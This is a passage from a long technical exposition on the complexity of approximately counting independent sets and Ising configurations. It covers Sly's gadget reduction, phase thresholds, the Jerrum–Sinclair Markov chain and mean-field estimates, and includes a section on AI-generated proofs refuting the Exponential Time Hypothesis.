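For large n this expression grows like e^(nΦ(α, β)) for an explicit function Φ, so nearly all the average weight comes from the pairs (α, β) where Φ is largest. Up to λ_c there is one such pair, with α = β. Above λ_c there are two, mirror images of each other. At Δ = 3 and λ = 6, one side has about 75 per cent of its vertices on and the other about 5 per cent. The tree recursion at this activity alternates between probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21, and counting the third neighbour gives the same percentages.

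The best balanced choice at λ = 6 has 35 per cent of each side on, and its value of Φ is smaller by about 0.021. With 1,000 vertices on each side, the balanced sets therefore contribute roughly e^-21, or about one part in a billion, of the average weight. A chain that changes one vertex at a time has to pass through these rare sets to get from sets crowded on one side to sets crowded on the other.

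A few exceptional graphs can dominate an average over random graphs, so the average may not describe a typical graph. But Mossel, Weitz and Wormald had proved that, for λ slightly above λ_c, almost every such graph splits its weight in this way. They concluded that local chains are exponentially slow there and conjectured that λ_c is the threshold for all efficient algorithms. Sly calls the side of the graph containing more of an independent set's vertices the set's phase. Proving the conjecture still required a way to use the phase in a computation.

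### Wiring the switches together

Sly leaves a small number of vertices on each side with degree Δ − 1, so that one random graph can be connected to another without exceeding degree Δ. Given the phase, the states of these vertices, called terminals, are nearly independent. Each terminal is on with probability q₊ if its side is the crowded one and q₋ otherwise. At Δ = 3 and λ = 6, these probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21.

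The terminals must be very close to independent because the construction uses so many of them. Sly gets closer to independence by adding trees whose leaves are the old terminals, and uses only the roots as the new terminals. The influence of a tree's leaves on its root shrinks doubly exponentially with the tree's height, so short trees remove almost all the remaining dependence. The random graph with these trees attached is called a gadget.

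Now join two gadgets by k edges between their left terminals and k edges between their right terminals. Each new edge forbids the configurations in which both of its ends are on. If the ends are on with probabilities q and q′, the edge keeps a fraction 1 − qq′ of the weight. One left edge and one right edge together keep

- (1 − q₊²)(1 − q₋²) if the gadgets are in the same phase,
- (1 − q₊q₋)² if they are in opposite phases.

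The second number minus the first is (q₊ − q₋)², so opposite phases always keep a larger fraction. With the figures above, the fractions are 13/36 for equal phases and 25/36 for opposite phases. Each pair of connecting edges therefore multiplies the weight of opposite phases relative to equal phases by B = 25/13 ≈ 1.92, and k pairs multiply it by B^k.

Let H be a graph with m vertices whose maximum cut we want. Put a gadget at each vertex and k pairs of connecting edges along each edge of H. A choice of phase for every gadget divides the vertices of H into two groups, and the edges of H between the groups are exactly those whose gadgets are in opposite phases. There are 2^m such choices, all equally heavy before the wiring, so

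Z ≈ C · (the average of B^(k·cut) over all 2^m choices),

where "cut" is the number of edges between the two groups. The constant C depends only on the partition function of a single gadget and on known factors, and the assumed counting algorithm can estimate the gadget's partition function too. The average is at most B^(k·maxcut), and it is at least 2^(−m) times that because the best choice is one of the 2^m.

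For the triangle with k = 4, two of the eight choices cut no edges and six cut two, so the average is (2 + 6·B^8)/8 ≈ 140.5. Taking logarithms and dividing by 4·ln B places the maximum cut between 1.89 and 2.69, so it must be 2. For a general H, the two bounds differ by less than one edge once k exceeds m·ln 2/ln B, about 1.06m here. Sly's gadgets have far more terminals than that. If a gadget has about n^θ terminals for a small constant θ, H may have up to n^(θ/4) vertices, and each edge of H gets n^(3θ/4) connections on each side.

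An efficient algorithm that estimated Z within a factor of 2 would thus solve MAX-CUT exactly. The gadget is random and has the required properties only with high probability, so such an algorithm would imply NP = RP rather than P = NP.

For the edge-checking network, each choice of phases is a separate scenario in which the output unit fires. The connecting edges make some scenarios exponentially more likely than others, so a good relative estimate of the firing probability requires knowing the probability of the most likely ones. Each gadget is well understood on its own, and the difficulty comes from the 2^m combinations of phases.

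### Every activity above the threshold

The window above λ_c comes from one step of the proof. To show that a typical gadget behaves like the average, Sly compares the average of Z² with the square of the average of Z. Since Z² is a sum over pairs of independent sets, the comparison works if the pairs that dominate the sum look like two independent draws. This requires an explicit function of several variables to have its maximum at a particular point. Sly could check this for λ close to λ_c and, with computer assistance, for λ = 1 and Δ = 6.

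The second calculation settles unweighted counting. Unless NP = RP, no efficient approximation scheme counts the independent sets of graphs of maximum degree 6 or more. Weitz's algorithm handles degree 5 and below. With fair coins and degree 6, in each phase about 41 per cent of the vertices on one side are on, and about 4 per cent on the other. The ratio B for a pair of connecting edges is only about 1.16, so the wiring needs more terminals, but the argument is unchanged.

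Galanis and four colleagues then verified the condition for every λ > λ_c at all degrees except 4 and 5. In 2012 two independent papers proved the remaining cases. Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda solved the optimization problem by relating it to tree recursions. In *The Computational Hardness of Counting in Two-Spin Models on d-Regular Graphs*, Sly and Sun (2012) proved that on bipartite graphs with few short cycles, (ln Z)/n converges to the value physicists had predicted from the tree. They derived the behaviour of the two phases from that limit, without comparing Z² with Z.

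Sly and Sun also proved a stronger result: for each Δ and each λ > λ_c there is a c > 0 such that approximating Z within a factor of e^(cn) is NP-hard. They take H to be a graph in which every vertex has three neighbours, because even approximating the maximum cut of such graphs to within a small constant factor is NP-hard. To keep every degree exactly Δ, they delete edges inside the gadgets and use the freed slots for the connections. The gadgets have a fixed size, however large H is, so the wired graph has only a constant times m vertices. An error of a small constant fraction in the cut therefore corresponds to a factor exponential in the size of the whole graph.

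This is close to the worst possible outcome, because the partition function always lies between 1 and (1+λ)^n, so a constant guess is already within a factor of e^(Cn) for some larger C. Above λ_c, an efficient algorithm guaranteed to work on all graphs of maximum degree Δ can at most reduce the constant in the exponent.

### How the cost grows across the threshold

These theorems fix λ and let the graph grow. Ju and colleagues, in their preprint of November 2026, let λ approach the threshold as the graph grows. They write λ = (1+δ)λ_c, where δ ≥ 0 is the relative distance above the threshold. At δ = 0, where the mixing time is still polynomial, they reduce the bound at maximum degree 3 from about n^8 steps to about n^3. For small δ, the mixing time on the worst graph of maximum degree Δ is

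exp(Θ(nδ²/Δ)), up to factors polynomial in n,

where Θ means that the exponent lies between two constant multiples of nδ²/Δ. The lower bound holds for each fixed Δ.

The square of δ comes from the shape of the barrier between the two phases. Let ρ be the difference between the fractions of the two sides that are on. Near the threshold, the logarithm of the average weight at imbalance ρ, divided by the number of vertices, is a constant plus

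Aδρ² − Bρ⁴,

where A is of order Δ and B here is another constant, of order Δ³. At δ = 0 this expression has a single flat maximum at ρ = 0. For δ > 0 it has two maxima, at ρ² = Aδ/(2B), and they are higher than the middle by A²δ²/(4B), which is of order δ²/Δ. In a graph with n vertices the middle is therefore lighter than the phases by a factor exponential in nδ²/Δ, and a local chain must cross it.

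The same expression explains why mixing is slower at the threshold than below it. At δ = 0 only the term Bρ⁴ limits the imbalance, so the difference in the number of occupied vertices fluctuates on a scale of n^(3/4) instead of n^(1/2). Because this difference changes by one vertex at a time, it needs about n^(3/2) steps, the square of that distance, to cross its range. Ju and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order.

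It follows that worst-case mixing is polynomial exactly when δ is at most of order √(Δ·ln n/n). If δ = n^(−1/3), which lies above that boundary, the exponent nδ²/Δ equals n^(1/3)/Δ, so the mixing time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than e^n. Multiplying the number of vertices by eight doubles this exponent. With maximum degree 3 and 10^18 vertices, δ is one millionth, λ is 4.000004, and the exponent is about 330,000. A simple comparison with the chain at λ_c gives only exp(O(nδ)), where nδ is 10^12. These figures omit the unknown constants, and the proof of the upper bound requires δ ≤ 2^-18, which n^(−1/3) reaches only at about 10^16 vertices. The example therefore shows how the mixing time grows but gives no running time for a graph of practical size.

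Slow Glauber dynamics does not rule out a better algorithm, so Ju and colleagues also built a reduction that applies to any algorithm. They start from SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment that makes it true, and turn a formula of length s into a MAX-CUT problem on a graph with m vertices, where m exceeds s only by logarithmic factors. They then replace each vertex with a gadget of about Δ/δ² vertices, just large enough for a barrier of constant height. The wired graph has n ≈ mΔ/δ² vertices, so nδ²/Δ ≈ m, which is the length of the formula up to logarithmic factors.

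At δ = n^(−1/3), an algorithm that ran in time exp(O(n^(1/6))), where the exponent is the square root of the one for Glauber dynamics, would solve SAT in time about exp(√s), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. No known algorithm for general SAT is nearly that fast. A polynomial-time algorithm at this δ, or at δ = n^(−1/2+ξ) for any fixed ξ between 0 and 1/2, would imply NP = RP. So unless NP = RP, the boundary for all efficient algorithms has the same power of n as the one for Glauber dynamics.

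The conclusions also hold for an algorithm that only has to estimate Z to within a factor of exp(c·nδ²/Δ), for a small absolute constant c. At δ = n^(−1/3) this factor is exponential in n^(1/3), and efficient estimation is still impossible unless NP = RP.

### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Showing that a problem takes exponential time requires a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP. Since 1999, most researchers have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that year. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set so that every clause has at least one true entry, where each clause contains three variables or negated variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables.

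On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its AI models, that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with a proof by its own models. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, summarized the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed clause length, the OpenAI algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in time

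2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent is smaller than cn for every c > 0 once n is large enough. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but for a slightly weaker bound.

The refutation is widely believed but not yet certified. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false, and he pointed to shorter follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine OpenAI's work, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they asked readers not to treat their participation as a certification. A month later, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reported that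 no human had confirmed either company's proof. It also quoted Anthropic's paper, which acknowledges that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof. Novaknown is a small site, and its account is somewhat hard to reconcile with O'Donnell's follow-up proof, but no completed independent review had appeared by then.

The hardness theorems for the hard-core model hold whether or not the claimed 3-SAT algorithm is correct. They assume only that NP ≠ RP. Refuting that assumption would require a polynomial-time algorithm, and the claimed running time is far larger than any polynomial. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method would overtake the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

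Exponential lower bounds do need restating, because the preprints' results, if correct, also speed up exact counting of independent sets on graphs of fixed maximum degree, at every activity. To count the sets, one writes the graph as a formula with a variable for each vertex and a clause "not both" for each edge, adds a small circuit that fixes the number of occupied vertices, and counts the solutions for each possible value of that number. Ju and colleagues note that this gives the exact partition function in time 2^(O(n/√log n)), which contradicts any claim that exact counting takes time 2^(cn) on these graphs.

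*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with an older and weaker one from Stearns and Hunt (1990). Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because they divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which is smaller than any fixed positive power of n. For finding a largest independent set in a graph with n vertices, ETH ruled out time 2^(o(n)), while SH still rules out time 2^(n^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show that many of the known exponential bounds survive with a similarly small loss. But Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on such bounds, estimated that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old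 Computer Science Theory*.

The transfer from hard-core counting to SAT still holds, because it assumes no lower bound on SAT's running time. At δ = n^(−1/3), Glauber dynamics is also much faster than converting the problem to SAT and running the new algorithms. Its running time has an exponent of order n^(1/3), compared with n/√log n for the SAT route.

### Bipartite graphs

Sly's reduction does not show that approximate counting is hard on bipartite graphs. His gadgets are bipartite, but the graph he builds from them is bipartite only if H is, because the connecting edges run from left to left and from right to right. If H is bipartite, swapping the left and right labels in the gadgets on one side of H makes every connecting edge run between left and right. But then the maximum cut of H contains all its edges and is easy to compute. The simpler argument with a very large activity also fails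 on bipartite graphs, because matching algorithms find their largest independent sets in polynomial time.

No one has found an efficient approximation scheme for counting above λ_c that works on all bipartite graphs, or proved that approximate counting on them is NP-hard. Ju and colleagues prove that Glauber dynamics mixes slowly on certain graphs, which can be bipartite. On some of these graphs, every chain that changes fewer than about nδ²/Δ vertices per step takes exponentially long to mix. Slow mixing does not show that counting is hard, though, because an algorithm that treats the two phases separately does not have to cross between them.

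At large λ this approach works on typical bipartite graphs. A typical independent set then occupies most of one side, say the right, and has only a few stray vertices on the left. Start from the case where the left side is empty and each right vertex is free, which has total weight (1+λ)^n for n vertices per side. Turning on a set S of left vertices multiplies the weight by λ^|S| and forces all the neighbours of S off, which removes a factor 1+λ for each neighbour. The relative weight of S is

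λ^|S| / (1+λ)^|N(S)|,

where N(S) is the set of neighbours of S. If small sets always have many more neighbours than members, a property called expansion, these weights are tiny. The stray vertices then form small, nearly independent clusters, and a short sum over cluster shapes gives ln Z accurately. Physicists call the clusters polymers.

In a random bipartite graph of degree 6 with 50 vertices on each side and λ = 4, a single occupied vertex on the otherwise empty side has relative weight 4/5^6, about 0.00026. It can be in any of 50 positions, so single vertices raise the total by 1.3 per cent, and larger clusters add very little. Adding the two phases gives Z ≈ 2 · 5^50 · 1.013, so the edge-checking network fires with probability about 2.3 × 10^-35. Nearly all of this comes from the event that one entire side is off. The probability is far too small to estimate by sampling, but this short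 calculation estimates it even though λ is more than five times λ_c(6) ≈ 0.76.

Other researchers have proved that such methods work on bipartite expanders at large activities, and Ju and colleagues cite recent algorithms that cover every activity on typical random regular bipartite graphs of sufficiently large degree. The argument depends on expansion. In the sixteen disjoint copies of K_{3,3}, turning on all three left vertices of one copy forces off only three right vertices. This change has relative weight λ³/(1+λ)³, which approaches 1 as λ grows, so at large activities the graph has about 2^16 dominant patterns instead of two. Because the copies are disjoint, their partition functions multiply. When many such parts are weakly linked, neither the expansion-based methods nor this multiplication applies in general, and bipartite graphs of this kind remain part of the open problem.

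## The Ising model: a phase transition with and without hardness

In the hard-core model, approximate counting becomes hard at the activity where the infinite tree loses uniqueness. The Ising model, a simplified description of a magnet, loses uniqueness at two parameter values, but approximate counting becomes hard at only one of them.

Each vertex of a graph has a spin, either + or −. A configuration gets a factor B for every edge whose ends agree and a factor 1 for every edge whose ends disagree, so

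Z(B) = Σ_σ B^(number of agreeing edges in σ),

where the sum runs over all 2^n ways to assign spins to the n vertices. If B is above 1, neighbouring spins tend to agree and the model is ferromagnetic. If B is below 1, they tend to differ and the model is antiferromagnetic. In physical terms, the further B is from 1, the lower the temperature. A triangle has two configurations in which all three edges agree and six in which only one does, so Z = 2B³ + 6B. The disagreeing edges of a configuration always form a cut of the graph, and *The Ising Partition Function* (2017) notes that Z can therefore be read as a polynomial that counts cuts by size.

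### Edges that pass or fail

To turn Z into the probability of a rare output, draw the n spins with fair coins. For B < 1, let each agreeing edge pass with probability B, independently of the others, and let every disagreeing edge pass. For B > 1, the disagreeing edges carry the penalty, so let each of them pass with probability 1/B and let every agreeing edge pass. On a graph with m edges,

- P(every edge passes) = Z(B)/2^n if B < 1,
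- P(every edge passes) = Z(B)/(2^n · B^m) if B > 1.

A small network can check this event if it has one extra input c for each edge, which is on with probability 1−B in the first case and 1−1/B in the second. Let x_u be 1 for a + spin and 0 for a − spin. For B < 1, the two hidden units

ReLU(x_u + x_v + c − 2) and ReLU(c − x_u − x_v)

add up to 1 if c is on and the ends agree, and to 0 otherwise. For B > 1, the units ReLU(x_u − x_v + c − 1) and ReLU(x_v − x_u + c − 1) do the same for ends that disagree. The output unit from the hard-core network, ReLU(1 − S), then fires exactly when no edge fails.

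With B = 1/2, a single edge passes with probability 3/4. Treating the 144 edges of a 96-vertex graph of degree 3 as independent gives (3/4)^144, about 1.0 × 10^-18. The true probability is 6.2 × 10^-18 for sixteen copies of K_{3,3} and 6.0 × 10^-20 for twenty-four copies of K_4. The independence estimate is therefore too low for the first graph and too high for the second, whereas in the hard-core model it could only be too low. The error comes entirely from cycles, because if a set of edges contains no cycle, one can assign the spins outwards from a starting vertex, and the endpoints of each new edge agree with probability 1/2 regardless of the spins already assigned.

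### The antiferromagnetic threshold

Let R be the odds that a vertex of a tree is +, considering only the part of the tree below it. A vertex whose children have odds R_1, …, R_b has odds

R = ∏ (B·R_i + 1)/(R_i + B).

A small change in ln R_i changes ln R by at most |B−1|/(B+1) times as much, and by exactly that when R_i = 1. In the infinite tree of degree Δ each vertex has b = Δ−1 children, so the influence of the boundary dies out if (Δ−1)·|B−1|/(B+1) is below 1, which means

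(Δ−2)/Δ < B < Δ/(Δ−2).

For Δ = 3 this interval runs from 1/3 to 3, and for Δ = 6 from 2/3 to 3/2. Outside it, a distant boundary still affects a vertex's spin. At Δ = 3 and B = 1/4, a vertex high above an all-plus boundary is + with probability 87 per cent if the number of levels is even and 13 per cent if it is odd. At B = 4, the probability is 87 per cent above an all-plus boundary and 13 per cent above an all-minus one.

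Sinclair, Srivastava and Thurley (2011), in *Approximation algorithms for two-state anti-ferromagnetic spin systems on bounded degree graphs*, extended Weitz's deterministic algorithm to all B between (Δ−2)/Δ and 1. Without an external field the extension is fairly direct. The bound on changes in ln R holds for all values of the R_i, so fixing some spins in the walk tree cannot make the root more sensitive. An external field gives each vertex an extra weight for one of its spins, which corresponds to biased spin coins in the network. The fixed point then moves away from R = 1, and errors in ln R are no longer guaranteed to shrink for all B down to the threshold. Sinclair and colleagues found a more complicated function of the probability whose errors do shrink at every level. Weitz had claimed this result without publishing a proof. For any positive B below (Δ−2)/Δ, a strong enough field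 restores uniqueness, and with it the algorithm's guarantee on regular graphs.

Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda (2018) proved in *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* that, without a field, no efficient approximation scheme exists for B below the threshold (Δ−2)/Δ unless NP = RP. Sly and Sun independently proved hardness for every field at which the tree lacks uniqueness, even for estimates within a factor e^(cn). Both proofs adapt the gadget reduction from the hard-core model. With B = 1/2, the firing probability is therefore tractable to estimate if each spin enters three edge checks and NP-hard to estimate if it may enter six. Since (Δ−2)/Δ approaches 1 as Δ grows, every B below 1 is hard when the degree is unbounded.

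### The ferromagnetic transition and slow dynamics

Glauber dynamics resamples one spin at a time. For the ferromagnetic Ising model on random regular graphs, it mixes rapidly below the tree's transition at B = Δ/(Δ−2), a result that *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models* (2026) credits to Mossel and Sly. Above the transition, its mixing time from the worst starting point is exponential in n.

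Dynamics that flips one spin at a time must pass through evenly split configurations to get from the mostly-plus phase to the mostly-minus phase, and these configurations form the bottleneck. For example, suppose that every split of a graph into two equal halves cuts at least n/4 edges, and let B = 32. There are at most 2^n evenly split configurations, and each weighs at most 32^(−n/4) times as much as the all-plus configuration, so together they weigh at most 2^(−n/4) times as much as that one configuration.

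The symmetry that creates the two phases also makes the bottleneck easy to avoid on random graphs. Reversing every spin leaves the weight unchanged, so the two phases have equal total weight (ties are negligible), and a sampler can choose between them by flipping a fair coin. Galanis and Štefankovič (2026), in *Low-Temperature Sampling via Equilibrium Disagreements*, proved that Glauber dynamics started from the all-plus configuration reaches the distribution of the plus phase in n^(3/2+o(1)) steps. The result holds for typical random regular graphs of every degree Δ ≥ 3 and every fixed B above the transition. Their proof compares two independent samples from the same phase. The samples may differ at a constant fraction of the vertices, but these vertices usually form small tree-like clusters, which the dynamics can change one at a time.

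Galanis and Štefankovič obtained the corresponding result for the hard-core model on random regular bipartite graphs, at every fixed λ above λ_c and every degree, not just large ones. The two hard-core phases have no exact symmetry on a given graph, so a separate step computes the proportions in which to mix them. The procedure takes time n^(2+o(1)).

### Jerrum and Sinclair's change of variables

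These results cover typical random graphs. In 1993 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found a randomized approximation scheme for the ferromagnet that works on every graph at every B > 1. They avoided the bottleneck by replacing the sum over spins with a sum over sets of edges.

Write each spin σ_v as +1 or −1 and let t = (B−1)/(B+1). The factor for an edge uv is then

(B+1)/2 · (1 + t·σ_u·σ_v),

which equals B if the spins agree and 1 if they disagree. Multiplying out the m brackets gives one term for each subset A of the edges, consisting of t^|A| times the product of σ_u·σ_v over the edges in A. Now sum over all spins. If some vertex has an odd number of edges in A, its spin appears an odd number of times, and the contributions from + and − cancel. If every vertex has an even number, the spins multiply to 1 and the sum is 2^n. Hence

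Z(B) = 2^n · ((B+1)/2)^m · Σ t^|A|, summed over the even subsets A.

For a triangle, the even subsets are the empty set and the triangle itself, so Z = 8·((B+1)/2)³·(1 + t³), which is again 2B³ + 6B.

The factor in front of the sum is the estimate obtained by treating the edges as independent, and the sum over even subsets corrects it exactly. At B = 1/2, t is −1/3. The even subsets of K_4 are the empty set, four triangles and three four-cycles, which give 1 − 4/27 + 3/81 = 0.89. The independent estimate was too high for K_4 because the triangles contribute negative terms. K_{3,3} has nine four-cycles and six six-cycles, which together with the empty set give 1 + 9/81 + 6/729 = 1.12.

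If B > 1, t is positive, so every even subset has positive weight and the weights define a probability distribution. Sampling from it by changing one edge at a time is impossible, however, because adding or removing an edge changes the parity at both ends. Jerrum and Sinclair therefore allow all subsets and penalize the odd vertices. A subset A has weight

t^|A| · ξ^(number of odd vertices in A),

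with ξ between 0 and 1. At each step the chain does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks a random edge and proposes to add or remove it. It accepts the change if the weight does not fall, and otherwise accepts with probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Oveis Gharan (2024), in the lecture notes *An FPRAS for the Ferromagnetic Ising Model*, bounds the mixing time by order m³/ξ⁶.

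The proof shows that this chain has no bottleneck. The chain can move from a subset I to a subset F by changing the edges on which they differ, one path or cycle at a time. Only one path or cycle is ever partly finished, so few vertices have an unexpected parity. Each subset along the route has a mirror subset, which has edges from I where the current subset has edges from F, and vice versa. The product of the weights of the current subset and its mirror is at least ξ⁴ times the product of the weights of I and F. One can also reconstruct I and F from the mirror subset and the current move, so not too many routes can use the same move.

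The algorithm estimates the sum by starting at ξ = 1, where the sum is exactly (1+t)^m, and multiplying ξ by 1 − 1/n at each stage. The ratio of each sum to the previous one is an average of (1 − 1/n)^(number of odd vertices), which is never much below 1/e, so a polynomial number of samples is enough. After about n·ln n stages (about 440 for 96 vertices), ξ reaches 1/n. The even subsets then have at least 1/e² (about 14 per cent) of the total weight, and the last step estimates their share from samples.

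Randall and Wilson later turned this estimate into a sampler of spin configurations. They used a third description of the model, the random-cluster model, which divides the graph into connected clusters and gives each cluster one random spin. All the spins in a large cluster can flip at once, so the sampler can move between the two phases without passing through balanced configurations.

The 1993 algorithm can take up to about n^10 time on dense graphs. Feng, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *An Õ(n²)-Time Sampler for Zero-Field Ferromagnetic Ising Models*, reduced this to about n² for any fixed B > 1. They merge densely connected groups of vertices, whose spins almost always agree, and run single-edge dynamics on the random-cluster model. They report that language models found the detailed proofs of both steps under their high-level guidance. At or below the tree threshold, Miao (2026), in *Near-linear-Time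 Sampling of the Ferromagnetic Ising Model at the Tree Uniqueness Threshold*, samples even subsets in nearly linear time. Glauber dynamics can need on the order of n^(3/2) updates at the threshold, so its slowdown there is not inherent to the sampling problem.

According to *The Ising Partition Function*, the best deterministic algorithm known in 2017 for the ferromagnet without a field relied on correlation decay and worked only up to the transition at B = Δ/(Δ−2). No deterministic method came close to the range of Jerrum and Sinclair's randomized algorithm.

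### Consistent and inconsistent fields

In the original model, the penalty ξ corresponds to an external field. If each + spin has an extra weight λ, the factor for a vertex v is (λ+1)/2 · (1 + ξ·σ_v), with ξ = (λ−1)/(λ+1). Multiplying out these factors along with those for the edges gives the sum over all subsets, with ξ as the penalty for each odd vertex. Jerrum and Sinclair's chain therefore handles the ferromagnet in a field, and its final stage, at ξ = 1/n, corresponds to a very weak field.

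If the field varies from vertex to vertex, each odd vertex v contributes its own factor ξ_v, which is negative where the field favours −. The number of odd vertices is always even, so if all the fields point the same way (a consistent field), the product of these factors is never negative and the weights still define a distribution. If some vertices favour + and others favour −, some subsets have negative weight and the chain is no longer defined.

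With inconsistent fields the problem itself appears to become harder. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that approximating Z is then #BIS-hard, as *The Complexity of Ferromagnetic Two-spin Systems with External Fields* (2014) recounts. It is therefore at least as hard as approximately counting independent sets in bipartite graphs, a problem of unknown difficulty. This holds even on bipartite graphs of bounded degree, according to *Approximation algorithms for the random-field Ising model* (2021). The two problems are connected through bipartite ferromagnets whose field favours + on the left and − on the right. Reversing the meaning of the spins on the right turns such a model into an antiferromagnet with the same field everywhere, which closely resembles the hard-core model on a bipartite graph.

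Attraction between neighbours does not make approximate counting easy in every model. Miao notes that the attractive Potts model, which has three or more spin values instead of two, has its own threshold above which approximate counting is #BIS-hard.

### Where the hardness comes from

On random regular bipartite graphs, the ferromagnet has two phases above its transition and the antiferromagnet has two phases below its own, so either could serve as the switch in Sly's reduction. When switches are connected in the antiferromagnet, as in the hard-core model, the connecting edges favour opposite phases, and the heaviest arrangement is a maximum cut. In the ferromagnet they favour equal phases, so the heaviest arrangement has every switch in the same phase whatever the graph is, and no search is needed to find it. The phase transition supplies the switches, but hardness also needs connections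 that compete with one another in a way that encodes a hard problem.

On a bipartite graph with no field, the antiferromagnet has no competition. Reversing the spins on one side exchanges agreeing and disagreeing edges, so Z(B) = B^m · Z(1/B), and Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm estimates Z for every positive B. Odd cycles create competition, because the edges of a triangle cannot all disagree, but they do not always make estimation hard. *Polynomial-time approximation algorithms for the antiferromagnetic Ising model on line graphs* (Dyer, Heinrich, Jerrum and colleagues, 2021) gives efficient algorithms for line graphs, which can contain many triangles. A line graph has a vertex for each edge of another graph and joins two vertices if the corresponding edges share an endpoint, so three edges that meet at one vertex form a triangle.

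Fixing the number of + spins can make the ferromagnet's partition function hard to approximate. In *Computational thresholds for the fixed-magnetization Ising model*, Carlson, Davies and colleagues (2021) studied the sum over configurations under this constraint. For B below Δ/(Δ−2), an efficient approximation scheme exists for every number of + spins. Above this threshold, an efficient scheme still exists if the numbers of + and − spins are unequal enough, but none exists if they are closer to balance, unless NP = RP. The imbalance separating these two cases is the average that an all-plus boundary produces in the infinite tree. At Δ = 3 and B = 4, the problem is hard when between about 5 and 95 per cent of the spins are +.

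Carlson and colleagues again replace vertices with gadgets in their proof. If exactly half the spins must be +, about half the gadgets must be in each phase, and the connecting edges still favour agreement. The heaviest arrangement is then a minimum bisection, the division of a graph into two equal halves with the fewest edges between them, which is NP-hard to find. In the edge-checking network, two more hidden units, ReLU(Σx_v − n/2) and ReLU(n/2 − Σx_v), impose the constraint on the spins. Each is connected to all n spin inputs. Adding them makes the firing probability, which Jerrum and Sinclair's method could otherwise estimate, NP-hard to approximate.

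## Mean-field, belief propagation and cumulant series as estimates

Weitz's algorithm and Jerrum and Sinclair's Markov chain have proven error bounds, but each covers only certain models and parameter values. Physicists and engineers often use rougher estimates of log Z that apply to any model. The three main ones are the mean-field approximation, belief propagation and truncated cumulant series. Each replaces the full dependence between the variables with something easier to compute.

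These methods estimate log Z, so an error of ε in the result multiplies the estimated probability by e^ε. An error of 0.01 per vertex multiplies it by 2.6 for 96 vertices and by e^100 for 10,000 vertices.

### The variational principle

Let w(x) be the weight of a configuration x and P(x) = w(x)/Z its probability. For any other distribution μ over configurations,

log Z = Σ μ(x)·log w(x) + H(μ) + KL(μ‖P),

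where H(μ) = −Σ μ(x)·log μ(x) is the entropy of μ and KL(μ‖P) = Σ μ(x)·log(μ(x)/P(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Substituting log P(x) = log w(x) − log Z in the last term confirms the identity. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when μ = P, so

log Z = max over μ of [Σ μ(x)·log w(x) + H(μ)].

Physicists call the first term the energy (up to sign) and the formula the Gibbs variational principle. The formula turns a sum into a maximization, but the maximum is over all distributions on 2^n configurations.

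The mean-field approximation restricts μ to product distributions, in which the variables are independent, so n numbers describe μ. Maximizing over a smaller set cannot give a larger value, so the mean-field estimate is a lower bound on log Z. The gap between the estimate and log Z equals the divergence between the best product distribution and P.

In the hard-core model a product distribution must give no weight to bad edges, so the vertices that are ever on must form an independent set. The best choice is a largest independent set, with each of its α vertices on with probability λ/(1+λ), which gives

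Z_MF = (1+λ)^α.

For K_{3,3} with fair coins, the mean-field estimate of Z is 8, so the estimated firing probability is 8/64 = 0.125. The true Z is 15. In effect, mean-field counts only the most likely way to avoid all bad edges by holding a fixed set of coins off.

The mean-field estimate can be good when one such event dominates. For the random bipartite graph of degree 6 with 50 vertices on each side and λ = 4, it gives 5^-50, about 1.1 × 10^-35, while the true probability is about 2.3 × 10^-35. Almost all of the missing factor of 2 comes from the second phase, in which the other side is off. But on general graphs, computing this estimate requires the independence number α, which is NP-hard to find.

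For the Ising model, write the spins as x_i = ±1 and the weight as exp(Σ J_ij·x_i·x_j), summed over pairs. A coupling J_ij corresponds to B = e^(2J_ij), apart from a constant factor for each edge. If spin i has average m_i, the mean-field estimate is the maximum of

Σ J_ij·m_i·m_j + Σ h(m_i),

where h(m) is the entropy of a single spin with average m. Setting the derivatives to zero gives m_i = tanh(Σ_j J_ij·m_j). Each spin responds only to the averages of its neighbours, so the estimate misses any tendency of two spins to fluctuate together.

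### How far off mean-field can be

Mean-field is accurate when each spin has many weak interactions. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries of the matrix J. Jain, Koehler and Mossel (2018), in *The Mean-Field Approximation*, proved that

log Z − log Z_MF ≤ 200·(n‖J‖_F)^(2/3)·log^(1/3)(n‖J‖_F + e).

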